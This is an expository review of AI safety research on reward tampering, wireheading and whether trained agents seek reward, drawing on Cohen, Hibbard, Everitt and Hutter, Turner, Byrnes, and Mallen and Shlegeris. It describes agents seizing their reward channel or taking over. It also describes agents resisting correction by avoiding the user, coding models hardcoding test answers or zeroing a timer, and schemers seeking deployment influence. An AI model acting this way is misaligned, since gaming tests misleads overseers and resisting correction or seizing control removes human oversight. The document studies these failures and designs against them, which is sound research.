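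Cohen doubts that weaker agents would show the same tendency on a smaller scale. An agent that cannot take over will lose its future reward if it does anything alarming, so its best plan is to behave well. This makes the view hard to test, because both Cohen and his critics would predict good behaviour from today's systems. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) extend the concern about seizing reward from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general, and argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable ones. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

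The 2022 paper also discusses five designs that might avoid the problem, along with its authors' concerns about them:

- A myopic agent counts only the reward it will get in, say, the next hour, which leaves too little time for a takeover to pay off.
- An imitation learner tries to do what a person would do, and no person has ever taken over the world.
- A quantilizer imitates a person performing unusually well, for example in the top tenth of their usual range, but it may select a strange action that its model of the person had merely failed to rule out.
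- A risk-averse agent judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad.
- An inverse reinforcement learner infers its goal from human behaviour instead of from rewards, but it could conclude that the purpose of the behaviour was to get human-like actions recorded on its machine.

Cohen would prefer developers to use only imitation, but much of his own work has been on risk aversion, which targets the second assumption. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), he and Hutter compare an ordinary agent with a pessimistic one. Both are unsure whether reward depends on their hardware or on how satisfied their operators are. The ordinary agent benefits from trying to seize the reward, because it will learn which model is right. The pessimistic agent assumes the worse outcome, that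 its operators will be dissatisfied and the reward will be low, so it never tries. Cohen and Hutter call this an informal argument and ask readers to demand more rigour from reassurances than from warnings.

The follow-up essay also considers an agent that knows it has stopped receiving rewards. It tries to maximise the reward it would have received, but it can no longer learn which model is correct. Cohen expects such an agent to pursue reward under both models at once. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and use vast resources both to protect it and to raise the number on the box. Because reward cannot go above 1 under either model, neither aim would displace the other. People might do well, even though the agent would never stop caring about the camera.

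### Cohen's estimate and his critics

The essay's main purpose was to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Cohen lists the ways in which humanity might survive and gives each a deliberately generous probability. He gives 20 percent to governments enforcing laws against dangerous agents, 28 percent to one group or a small alliance preventing everyone else from deploying them, 3 percent to hardly anyone careless ever running such an agent, and 10 percent to at least one of the six assumptions failing every time. He adds these up as if no two could happen together, which makes the total as large as possible. The total is 61 percent, leaving at least a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. These probabilities are personal judgements, and the result is very sensitive to the last one. If it were 60 percent instead of 10, the total would exceed 100 percent and the calculation would no longer give a minimum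 risk.

Several critics reject the idea that a capable agent would try to get reward at all. Some follow Alex Turner, who argues that reward shapes an agent without becoming its target. Cohen thinks it very unlikely that an agent could become far better than any person at collecting reward in all kinds of settings without trying to get it. In the series of video games, the agent has to treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing. Once it had learned that this works, it would try the same approach elsewhere.

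One commenter on the essay gives the example of a monk who can work out that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but still refuses them because they would change what he cares about. An agent could likewise understand exactly where its reward comes from and want something else. Cohen replies that he meant his first assumption to include deliberate investigation of the source of reward, and regrets not making that clear. He adds that the agent's deeper motives do not matter. In his example, if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, an observer could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in.

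The commenter still objects that a person who enjoys video games does not want a high score that comes from cheating. Such a player behaves like a reward-maximiser only if "reward" means the score they would have received without cheating. This is a serious objection, since the paper test works only on an agent that accepts the forged number as a success. The Snowden comparison does not answer it, because Snowden's reasons may not affect what happens at the gate, but an agent's reasons for wanting a high score determine whether it will hold up the paper.

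Cohen argues that competent play across sufficiently varied games deserves to be described as aiming at reward. A second commenter uses Cohen's conclusion to challenge this premise. If a very capable reward-maximiser would seize the score instead of playing, an agent that simply wanted to play well would beat it at video games, so skill at many games is not evidence of a desire for reward. Cohen's description fits an honest player and a cheat equally well until one of them has a chance to tamper.

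The two sides are closer on whether an agent would interfere with its reward channel. The first commenter quotes Quintin Pope, another critic of the idea that agents pursue reward. Pope expects an AI to want control of the button that delivers reward, because whoever holds the button can change the AI's values through further training. Even an agent that did not care about reward would then have a motive to seize the channel, to keep the goals it already had.

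## The view that an agent can be built to aim at the world

Cohen's agent has to learn its goal from its rewards, so it counts a forged reward as a success. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed an agent that would not make this mistake. It infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the state of the environment as the model represents it. The agent uses its observations as evidence about the world and gets no utility from the observations themselves.

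Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight. He was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he could not hear them, he believed they were resting. He cares about their happiness and judged that they were reasonably happy, although he was not observing them. His concern for them gives him a reason to avoid delusions, which would make his picture of how they were less accurate. He doesn't mind watching a film, which also replaces what he sees, because he knows it is make-believe and keeps it apart from his model of the real world.

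### Why falsified observations gain nothing

Hibbard worked through two small imaginary environments in which an agent can overwrite its own observations, as it could with a delusion box. One contains something like a switch, which keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it will be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overwrote its observations, it would have to guess blindly every time and would average 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

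In his other example, the agent's utility depends on a variable it never observes and has to infer from two others. The pattern connecting them breaks at random on about 1 percent of steps, so the agent has to keep watching. In both examples, overwriting the observations would only deprive the agent of information it needs.

Hibbard presents these as examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way. He also notes an exception, which is that an agent that had already learned the pattern of a perfectly predictable environment would lose nothing by blinding itself.

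Hibbard proves that an agent would not rewrite its utility function to count delusions as success, as long as it changes itself only for a strict improvement and nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. The agent would judge the change by its current utility function, and by that function the change would achieve nothing. In his 2013 note, Hibbard gives the same reason for not becoming addicted to methamphetamine.

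### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and Hutter put Hibbard's remedy and several others into a common framework in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised in 2021 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna). They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They look instead for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper, however capable it becomes.

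They use causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what in the agent's situation. A square stands for one of the agent's decisions, a diamond for something the agent tries to maximise, such as reward, and a circle for any other event or quantity. A solid arrow means one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop, so a reader can trace the consequences of an action by following the arrows forwards.

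In the greenhouse, one path runs from the controller's action to the air temperature, then to the thermometer reading and the reward. If the controller can also edit the program that scores the readings, another path runs from its action through the program to the reward. An agent can influence only things downstream of its actions, and it has a reason to influence only things upstream of the reward. So it may want to change anything on a path from an action to the reward. If something affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions, though, the agent can gain from influencing it only by getting better information.

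A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If the scoring program already gave full marks to every reading, the path would still be there, but the controller would gain nothing by editing the program. The absence of a path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, provided the diagram is accurate. Even then, the diagram only shows what the agent could gain from, and Everitt and Hutter note that its actual behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, its training data and chance.

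### When the agent can change the reward function

Their running example is a simple grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. Two settings determine how much reward the agent gets for each diamond and each rock in the area, and by mistake they initially reward rocks and penalise diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip each setting between −1 and +1 by stepping on a particular tile. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the most it could earn per step would be:

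| State of the reward function | Each diamond | Each rock | Best reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial mistake | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| After the user's correction | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| After tampering | +1 | +1 | 3 |

A standard reinforcement-learning agent will set both values to +1 and collect everything. In the diagram, this strategy follows the path from the agent's action to the later reward function and then to the reward.

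The remedy is to have the agent judge future outcomes by the reward function it has now. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested this for programs that can rewrite their own code. If *S*ₜ is the state of the grid at time *t* and Θₜ is the reward function at that time, a standard agent adds up *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) over the future. The modified agent, choosing at time *k*, adds up *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), so later reward functions no longer affect the rewards it adds up. The agent might do better by its own standards if its current function were different, but its next action comes too late to change that function.

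The user can still change the reward function by correcting the settings. The agent would then push diamonds instead of rocks, which scores lower under its present function. An agent that takes this into account will avoid the user, leave the tiles alone and gather rocks. It has a distal goal and doesn't forge its reward, but it protects that goal from correction. Aiming at the world therefore does not remove every reason for power-seeking.

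Everitt and Hutter's solution is an agent that plans as though it will use its current reward function for all its later choices. The agent sets off to collect rocks and doesn't detour to avoid the user. Once the user corrects it, it gathers diamonds. This design removes the arrow from the later reward function to the agent's later action. It also leaves the agent with no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

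These results depend on assumptions that appear in the diagrams as missing arrows. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent was willing to cooperate.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) reports a test in a similar grid, where the agent could push around the words that stated which objects earned reward. The words initially specified diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to change the words and collect rocks. A modified agent did not, so it earned less reward but collected more diamonds. Its designers had already told it what to count, so it had learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could deliver, and it maximised whichever one the current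 wording specified.

Another remedy is for the agent to treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function that it cannot alter. In the original grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. It aims only to make the user's feedback more informative, though Everitt and Hutter warn that this could include interrogating the user by force. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a related method that trains the agent on approval and decouples the collection of that approval from the agent's behaviour. They found that it scaled to complex 3D environments where tampering was possible.

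### When the agent can falsify the input

In another version of the grid, the reward function is sound but relies on what the agent sees. The agent can see only four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, which stays in place as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. Its action changes the camera, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. An agent that needs the same camera to find its way has some reason to keep the view clear, but that reason disappears if the reward function uses a separate camera.

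In principle, the designers could have the agent judge the future by how its camera works now, just as it can judge the future by its current reward function. But the relationship between the state of the world and what a camera records is usually far too complex for a designer to write down. A reward function is easier to handle because it is usually a program on a nearby computer, so the agent can have a copy to plan with.

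The reward function could instead take the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input, and withhold reward from any agent that had stepped on the picture tile. In this grid, a suitable function would give reward only if the agent moved up once, moved right once and then stopped. So a safe reward function exists, but anyone able to write it would already know the solution and could program the agent to carry it out.

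The more practical alternative, proposed by Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens remembers doing so, just as the greenhouse agent remembers using the brick, so it does not come to believe that there are more diamonds. According to Everitt and Hutter, observations then serve only to "ground the agent's beliefs in reality". The diagram no longer has a direct arrow from the observation to the reward, but the observation still affects the reward indirectly, through the beliefs. The remedy therefore depends on how accurately the agent's beliefs reflect the world, as well as on removing the direct arrow.

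| Remedy | Change to the diagram | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the future by the current reward function | Removes the arrow from the later reward function to the reward | The agent may resist correction |
| Also plan as though that function will never change | Removes the arrow from the later reward function to the later action | The agent does not protect the function from accidents |
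| Compute reward from the whole history | Removes no path, but adds the agent's past actions to what the reward function receives | The designer must be able to recognise success from the history |
| Compute reward from beliefs | Removes the direct arrow from the observation to the reward | The reward function may misinterpret the beliefs |

### Whether the agent would deceive itself

An agent whose goal depends on its beliefs might seem to have a reason to tamper with its memory instead of its camera. Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would let a person believe that the world was perfect.

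Whether the agent would use such a machine depends on which beliefs it uses to score its plans. Suppose it has to choose between gathering diamonds and giving itself a false memory of having gathered them. If it scores the future states it now expects, the false memory is worthless, because it expects that plan to leave the goal area empty, however confident it would later be. To build an agent that would deceive itself, a designer would have to make it predict its own future mental states and score those instead. That agent would have a goal about its own beliefs, while the first only uses its beliefs to choose a plan.

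Learning can also cause problems, because a new model may store the same belief differently. For example, an agent 90 percent confident that a diamond is in place might store this as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version of its model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still took the first number as the probability of a diamond would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresaw this might try to keep its old model. Everitt and Hutter again propose making the agent ignore such changes when it plans.

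They also discuss a failure that already occurs in practice, in which an agent's planner finds plans that its world model overrates. They expect this to be less dangerous than other kinds of tampering, since plans that work only in the model usually make the agent ineffective.

### What the designer has to point to

All of these remedies assume that something in the agent's model corresponds to a diamond, and that the designer can attach the goal to it. Hibbard recognised this difficulty. His agent learns its model after the designer has written its utility function, so the function has to begin as a description that the agent later matches to something in its model. A designer might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and add photographs and an address to identify him. But a description may match nothing in the model, or several things.

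How hard it is to build an agent that aims at the world depends on what the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer can supply the whole model in advance. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions. He says that designers who know nothing about an environment cannot define utility in terms of a model of it.

Some models are also hard for their designers to interpret. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out that writing a utility function by hand may be very difficult if the agent's model of the world is a neural network. They suggest that the agent could instead learn the function from rewards, starting with several candidate functions and treating each reward as evidence about which is correct.

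Without a further restriction, this agent would behave exactly like a standard reward-maximiser. In their example, a chess-playing agent is two-thirds confident that losing is worth −1 and one-third confident that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 on either view. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of +1. That report would convince it that losing is worth +1, so it expects this plan to be worth +1.

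To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter have the agent predict both the reward its sensor will report in each state and the reward its current beliefs about the candidate functions imply. If the sensor always reports 1, the two predictions will differ, and the agent is not allowed to take actions that lead there. Losing on purpose is then worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

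This rule prevents the agent from forging evidence for a more convenient goal. But one of the candidate functions might assign value to the sensor's report itself. That function would fit every reward the agent could receive, genuine or forged, as Cohen's proximal model did with the camera. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could still deceive itself if it initially gave such a function enough weight. Their main proof covers an agent that takes only one action and receives one reward.

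### Whether the model contains a diamond

Everitt and Hutter also ask why an agent would represent diamonds at all. If training teaches a model only to predict future observations, representing the positions of real diamonds helps it only when those positions could affect something it might see later. They could in the grid with the camera, because if the agent tries to tape up a fifth picture, all the pictures come off and it sees the actual grid again. So even a system that learns entirely from its inputs can benefit from representing things beyond them.

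The representation can also stop matching the world when the agent's theory changes. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. In one of his examples, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and then finds that there are five.

De Blanc looked for a translation between the two models that would let each predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. In the best translation his program found, the right-hand end of the new corridor corresponded to the right-hand end of the old one. The middle position had no clear counterpart and mapped almost equally to the two old inner positions. The agent's goal could be carried over because the end of the corridor had a close match in both models. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with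 a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones.

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) considers an AI that is trying to satisfy a person's values. People mostly care about latent variables, which they infer from their senses and do not observe directly. For example, a person may want other people to be happy, including people they will never meet, and would not be satisfied by a false belief that those people were happy. But the person's values make sense only within their own model of the world, and part of that model may be wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person.

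The pointers problem is to determine what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a latent variable, and what "corresponds" means. Wentworth thinks some concepts do have a counterpart, since even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. But the AI has to find the right counterpart. If it shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings, it may learn to prefer worlds in which atrocities stay out of the news. It would then be optimising people's estimates of how good a world is, which is close to the problem the belief-based remedy was meant to solve.

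On this view, therefore, an agent must be grounded to have a distal goal. If nothing in an agent's model corresponded to a diamond, the agent could not rank outcomes by the number of diamonds, and changing its reward function would not help. As de Blanc noted, a goal about inputs does not depend on such a correspondence. This point is the best support for the safety argument from research on agent design.

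It supports only half of the argument's second step, because it gives a reason to think that an ungrounded system could not have distal goals but does not show that the system would have proximal goals instead. If the description in Hibbard's utility function matches nothing, his agent fails or keeps searching for a match, and does not adopt its observations as a substitute goal. He adds that a designer who knew nothing about an environment would also have no way to choose a good goal about observations. He argues that a reward signal does not avoid this difficulty, because knowing that the signal accurately indicates what the agent should do is already significant knowledge about the environment.

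## The view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim

Hibbard's agent gets its goal from its designer, and Cohen's infers one from its rewards. Most systems trained today instead get whatever goals they have from a training algorithm that adjusts their weights. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people who expect such a system to aim at reward misunderstand what reward does to it.

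### One update, step by step

The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. The policy is the network that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. With made-up numbers, one update might go like this:

1. The robot's camera shows a can on the floor, and the policy gives "pick it up" a probability of 50 percent.
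2. The robot picks up the can and drops it in the bin.
3. The trainer presses the button, and the training program records a reward of 1.
4. The program works out how a small change to each weight would have altered the probability of that action.
5. It shifts the weights in the direction that raises the probability, by an amount proportional to the reward.
6. The next time the camera shows a can, the probability is 55 percent.

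The simplest rule of this kind is

Δθ = α *R* ∇ log π(*a*|*s*),

where θ stands for the weights, α for a fixed step size, *R* for the reward, and π(*a*|*s*) for the probability that the policy gave to action *a* after observation *s*. Suppose the policy has one weight, which starts at 0, the probability of picking up the can is 1/(1 + *e*^−θ), and α is 0.4. A reward of 1 then adds 0.2 to the weight, which gives the 55 percent above. A reward of 2 would add 0.4 and give 60 percent, and a reward of 0 would change nothing.

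The reward sets the size of the change and has no other role. It need not reach the policy as an input, so the robot could go through thousands of updates without ever representing reward. What it comes to value, on Turner's account, depends on which computations the updates strengthen. If the robot reached for the can because its rubbish detector fired, the update will probably strengthen the link between the detector and the arm. (Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. He later corrected this, because it is not true of policy-gradient methods in general.)

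Turner illustrates how reward shapes an agent with the example of eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts that led to the meal more likely to recur. Someone who was thinking that the shop was nearby and the company would be fun will have more thoughts like that, while someone who was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be will become more interested in reward. Turner accepts that the second case is a path to wireheading, but he sees no reason to expect it by default.

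Turner also uses the pizza example to test whether an agent is a reward-seeker, which he calls a "reward optimizer". Such an agent reliably prefers reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Because the test considers only choices, an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. The test gives an awkward result for people. Turner thinks most would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, although he does not equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal.

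### Whether the robot would press the button

Suppose the robot finds out that pressing the button triggers an update. Its decisions already come from computations about rubbish. Pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button again, and its training has given it no reason to want that. If it can foresee the change, it has a reason not to press the button, because a robot that cared about buttons would leave the rubbish on the floor.

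Turner disputes the common objection that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who want many other things. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours an interest in the object or in redness as much as an interest in reward.

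Theorems also guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but only if the agent explores far more than a real agent could. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner considers a very rewarding drug on the far side of the world. If the theorems' conditions held, the drug's high value would spread back through every step of the journey until the agent set off to get it.

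He concedes that if the robot bumps into the button early in training, the update will make it more likely to do so again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do. So on his account, what an agent ends up wanting depends partly on what it happened to try.

Turner also exempts AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. He agrees that it would kill its users and then control its own reward forever, but he doubts that any real training process leads to something like it. His argument therefore doesn't affect Ring and Orseau's results, but those results describe trained systems only if training produces the kind of agents Ring and Orseau defined.

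Turner's argument undermines the inference from "trained on reward" to "aims at reward", but it does not show that trained systems will aim at something else. Olli Järviniemi stresses this in a review posted under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He ranks the essay among the best of its year, but thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. On the same page, Turner describes a dispute with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose workshop slides presented reward maximisation as the natural result of reinforcement learning. One commenter suggests that Bengio meant what the training process searches for, while Turner meant what the trained policy pursues. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant the policy too.

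### Learners that plan

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour without using a model of the world to plan. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the conclusion does not hold even for these methods, because they can train a network that contains a planner.

His example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives more reward. If a simple network with no inputs is trained while the left lever gives more, it learns to always choose left. If the rewards are then swapped, it keeps choosing left until many more updates have undone the habit. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can receive its past rewards as input. After the same kind of training, it chooses the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even though its weights no longer change.

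Gwern explains that the network has learned something equivalent to Bayesian inference. Suppose the better lever pays 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the network behaves as if there is a 1 percent chance that the levers have just swapped. A failure is four times as likely if they have swapped, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. The odds start at 1 to 99. Three failures in a row raise them to 64 to 99, and a fourth raises them to 256 to 99, so the network should then switch levers.

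This is a good answer to the view that policy-gradient training can produce only habits. It does not show that the network is a reward-seeker by Turner's test, because the game's only task is to get reward, so nobody could offer the network the task and the reward separately.

Gwern adds that model-based agents pursue reward by design. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches through possible future moves. He argues that with enough search, its choices depend on wins and losses and no longer on rough guides such as the number of pieces captured. When programs of this type are ahead, they will give up pieces to make a win more certain. Turner replied that the search relies on a learned estimate of how good each position is, so the program could be pursuing something that only coincided with reward in the past. Gwern regards the estimate as a store of earlier results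 and thinks further search will correct its errors.

Even if Gwern is right about the search, AlphaZero has no model of its own hardware, so, like Cohen's chess program, it can pursue reward only by trying to win.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that future AI will plan with a model of the world, as people do, but he doubts that it would primarily want reward. As he explains in *Reward Function Design* (2025), an agent of this type judges its plans with a learned value function, which estimates how much reward they will bring. The reward function itself comes in only after the agent has acted, when the algorithm uses the result to correct the estimate. The size of the correction is

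δ = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *V*(*s*) is the estimate before a step, *r* is the reward received, and *V*(*s*′) is the estimate afterwards. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth a reward of 1. If the mouse had expected nothing, δ is 1, and the sound gains value as a sign of cheese.

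Byrnes thinks such learners mostly come to want the salient events that have usually come just before reward. An agent might want someone to press its reward button, for instance, without wanting to short-circuit the wire behind it. He gives the human example of an addictive drug, which a person's reward function would score highly once they took it. Many people who know this still refuse the drug, because their value function gives the plan a low score. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone or disulfiram, which Byrnes compares to editing their reward function to match their value function.

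*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an opposing pressure. Each correction brings the value function closer to the reward function, including its mistakes, so an agent that keeps learning will tend to exploit those mistakes, and Byrnes counts wireheading as a special case of this. The agent could resist by avoiding experiences that would change what it wants, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes, or its developers could stop the corrections. If they stopped them, the agent would keep its current goals, which might be wrong or might stop making sense when its picture of the world changed. As with Turner's concession about the button, the agent's goal therefore depends on its history, particularly on what it has tried and how long its desires have kept changing.

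De Font-Reaulx offers another reason why a planner might leave its reward alone. He argues that reward signals give a mind evidence about value, much as signals from the retina give it evidence about distance. A mind that forged its own reward would be creating something like an optical illusion, and could discount the signal because it knew the source. Cohen's agent also treats reward as evidence, but it takes seriously the hypothesis that its goal is the reward itself. De Font-Reaulx rules that out by assuming that the quantity a mind tries to maximise is separate from the signal. His argument therefore shows how an agent of that kind would behave, but not whether training would produce one.

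### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Language models that write code sometimes cheat on the tests that check it. Many readers took this as evidence against Turner's 2022 claim, and he replied in December 2025 with *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He points out that Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" for two things. One is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by tampering with the reward function. The other, often called specification gaming, is finding an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into the program. Turner's claim was about the first, and he says nearly all the observed cases are the second.

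The two sides therefore use "reward" in different senses. Gwern counts cheating on tests as optimising reward because it gets a high score from whatever does the grading, while Turner uses the word for the reward signal itself. A commenter on the later essay suggests an intermediate case, in which OpenAI's model o3 wanted to "solve the task" but understood the task as something closer to what a grader would accept than to what its user intended. The commenter doubts that o3 would have short-circuited its reward if it could.

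*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) draws a different distinction. In one case, training reinforces bad behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In the other, a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, which can happen after training, when there may be no reward for the model to seek.

Another commenter mentions an AI that was supposed to make a function run quickly and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This fits neither of Turner's categories neatly. Byrnes suggests asking two questions about such cases: where the AI intervenes on the causal chain from the world to the reward, and where on that chain its motive is aimed. He treats the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this input tampering. That answers only the first question, because the AI could have wanted a low reading, a high score or simply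 a finished task.

A model's account of its reasoning may not answer the second question either. Turner lists several things a model could mean by writing that it should do something to get a higher reward. It could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think. It could also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Turner has since become less confident in this view. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would develop other values before it knew what reward was, as people do. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. They may also have learned from that text that clever AIs seek reward, and act accordingly. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward-seeker spontaneously.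 He would accept that he was wrong if a published result described a system that, without instructions or examples teaching it to do so, chose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

### Why different aims can earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine these views in one framework. They start from the principle that training strengthens the patterns of thought that lead to their own strengthening. Their example is an AI that learns to write code. Its reward in each training episode is the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from a reward model, a network that scores the work.

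Mallen and Shlegeris draw this as a causal graph. The AI's actions affect the tests and the rating, which determine the reward. The reward strengthens the patterns of thought behind those actions, and the strengthened patterns then influence what the AI does in deployment, when people use it for real work. That influence may have long-run effects, such as more paperclips in the world. To predict whether training will favour a motive, they find what the motive aims at on the graph and ask whether an AI that pursued it would also gain influence in deployment.

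Suppose an exercise has ten tests, and one contains a mistake, so that correct code passes only nine. The AI can pass the tenth by writing the wrong answer it expects into the program. Leaving the reward model's rating aside, four possible aims would lead to these results:

| What the AI aims at | Where this lies on the graph | What it does about the faulty test | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
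| Reward | Just before the strengthening | Writes in the wrong answer, because this raises the reward | 10 |
| Long-term power, as a means to more paperclips | After deployment | Writes in the wrong answer, because a high reward helps its present aims survive training | 10 |
| A patchwork of proxies, including passing any test it is given | Before the reward | Writes in the wrong answer, because it wants to pass | 10 |
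| Correct code, as the designers intended | Before the reward | Leaves the correct code alone | 9 |

Mallen and Shlegeris call an AI with the second aim a schemer. They place reward-seekers in a wider group of "fitness-seekers", which aim at influence in deployment or at something that closely causes it. The first three aims are equally fit because they lead to the same behaviour in training, but they can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. In the model, training on faulty tests also works against the aim the designers wanted, which is a reason for concern.

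An AI could also aim at something that reward causes but that has no effect on training, such as the reward number in a log file. If the AI can edit the file, it will, and training will not strengthen that aim. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, and training will strengthen the aim as much as any other that leads the AI to pass them. As with the greenhouse controller, whether training strengthens one goal more than another depends on what the agent can tamper with.

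Equally fit aims are not equally likely to develop, so the model also includes other influences, which Mallen and Shlegeris group under "implicit priors". A single general aim may be simpler to represent than many special ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Long-term goals are more numerous than goals close to reward, which favours schemers. Habits tied to particular situations take less thought, which favours the patchwork. Developers' checks also matter, such as offering an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its aim, whereas an AI that wanted influence in deployment would refuse.

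Two papers use simple mathematical models to study which aim training would favour. In *Physics of RL* (2026), an AI either reasons about reward before it acts or relies on skills specific to the task, and training reinforces whichever approach earned the reward. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, then training on a wider variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even if it was rare at the start. Nobody has yet checked those assumptions against real training runs. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) emphasises the AI's starting point. Training reinforces strategies the AI already uses and makes them more common, so the same reward function can produce different ways of thinking in AIs that start out differently.

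Training therefore does not by itself determine how far along the causal chain an agent's goal will lie. This is also true of an ungrounded system, because the algorithm would update its weights by the same rule. In a typical policy-gradient run, the reward is a number in a program outside the policy, so a system that could not refer to anything outside itself could no more refer to its reward than to the rubbish on the floor. Its goal could still be about its inputs, but there are other possibilities. Mallen and Shlegeris count even a tendency to close every open bracket in code as a motivation, and that tendency concerns the system's own output. A system made up of many such tendencies could earn a high reward without caring what its inputs were.

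## Does missing reference to outside things leave inputs as the goal?

Research on agent design supports only half of the safety argument's second step. It gives no reason to think that an agent unable to refer to outside things would be left with its inputs as its goal. Philosophers of mind have studied the closely related question of how an animal's brain, which receives only light, sound and other stimulation, can have states about distant objects.

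### The toad and the worm

When an earthworm creeps past a toad, cells in the toad's midbrain called T5(2) cells fire, and the toad tries to catch the worm. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) describes the circuit. The retina sends signals to two other groups of cells, one that excites the T5(2) cells and one that inhibits them. The balance between the two makes the T5(2) cells respond to small, elongated things moving lengthwise. A piece of cardboard of the right shape also makes them fire.

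The worm reflects light, the light makes a worm-shaped pattern on the retina, and the pattern sends signals along the optic nerve. The light, the pattern and the signals all cause the firing, as the worm does. The distality problem is to explain why we should say that the firing represents the worm and not the pattern on the retina. Cohen took the terms "distal" and "proximal" from this problem. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson separates it from a dispute over whether the toad represents the object as a worm, as a snack or as a small moving thing. All three answers assume that the toad represents the object in front of it, and the distality problem is to explain what justifies that assumption.

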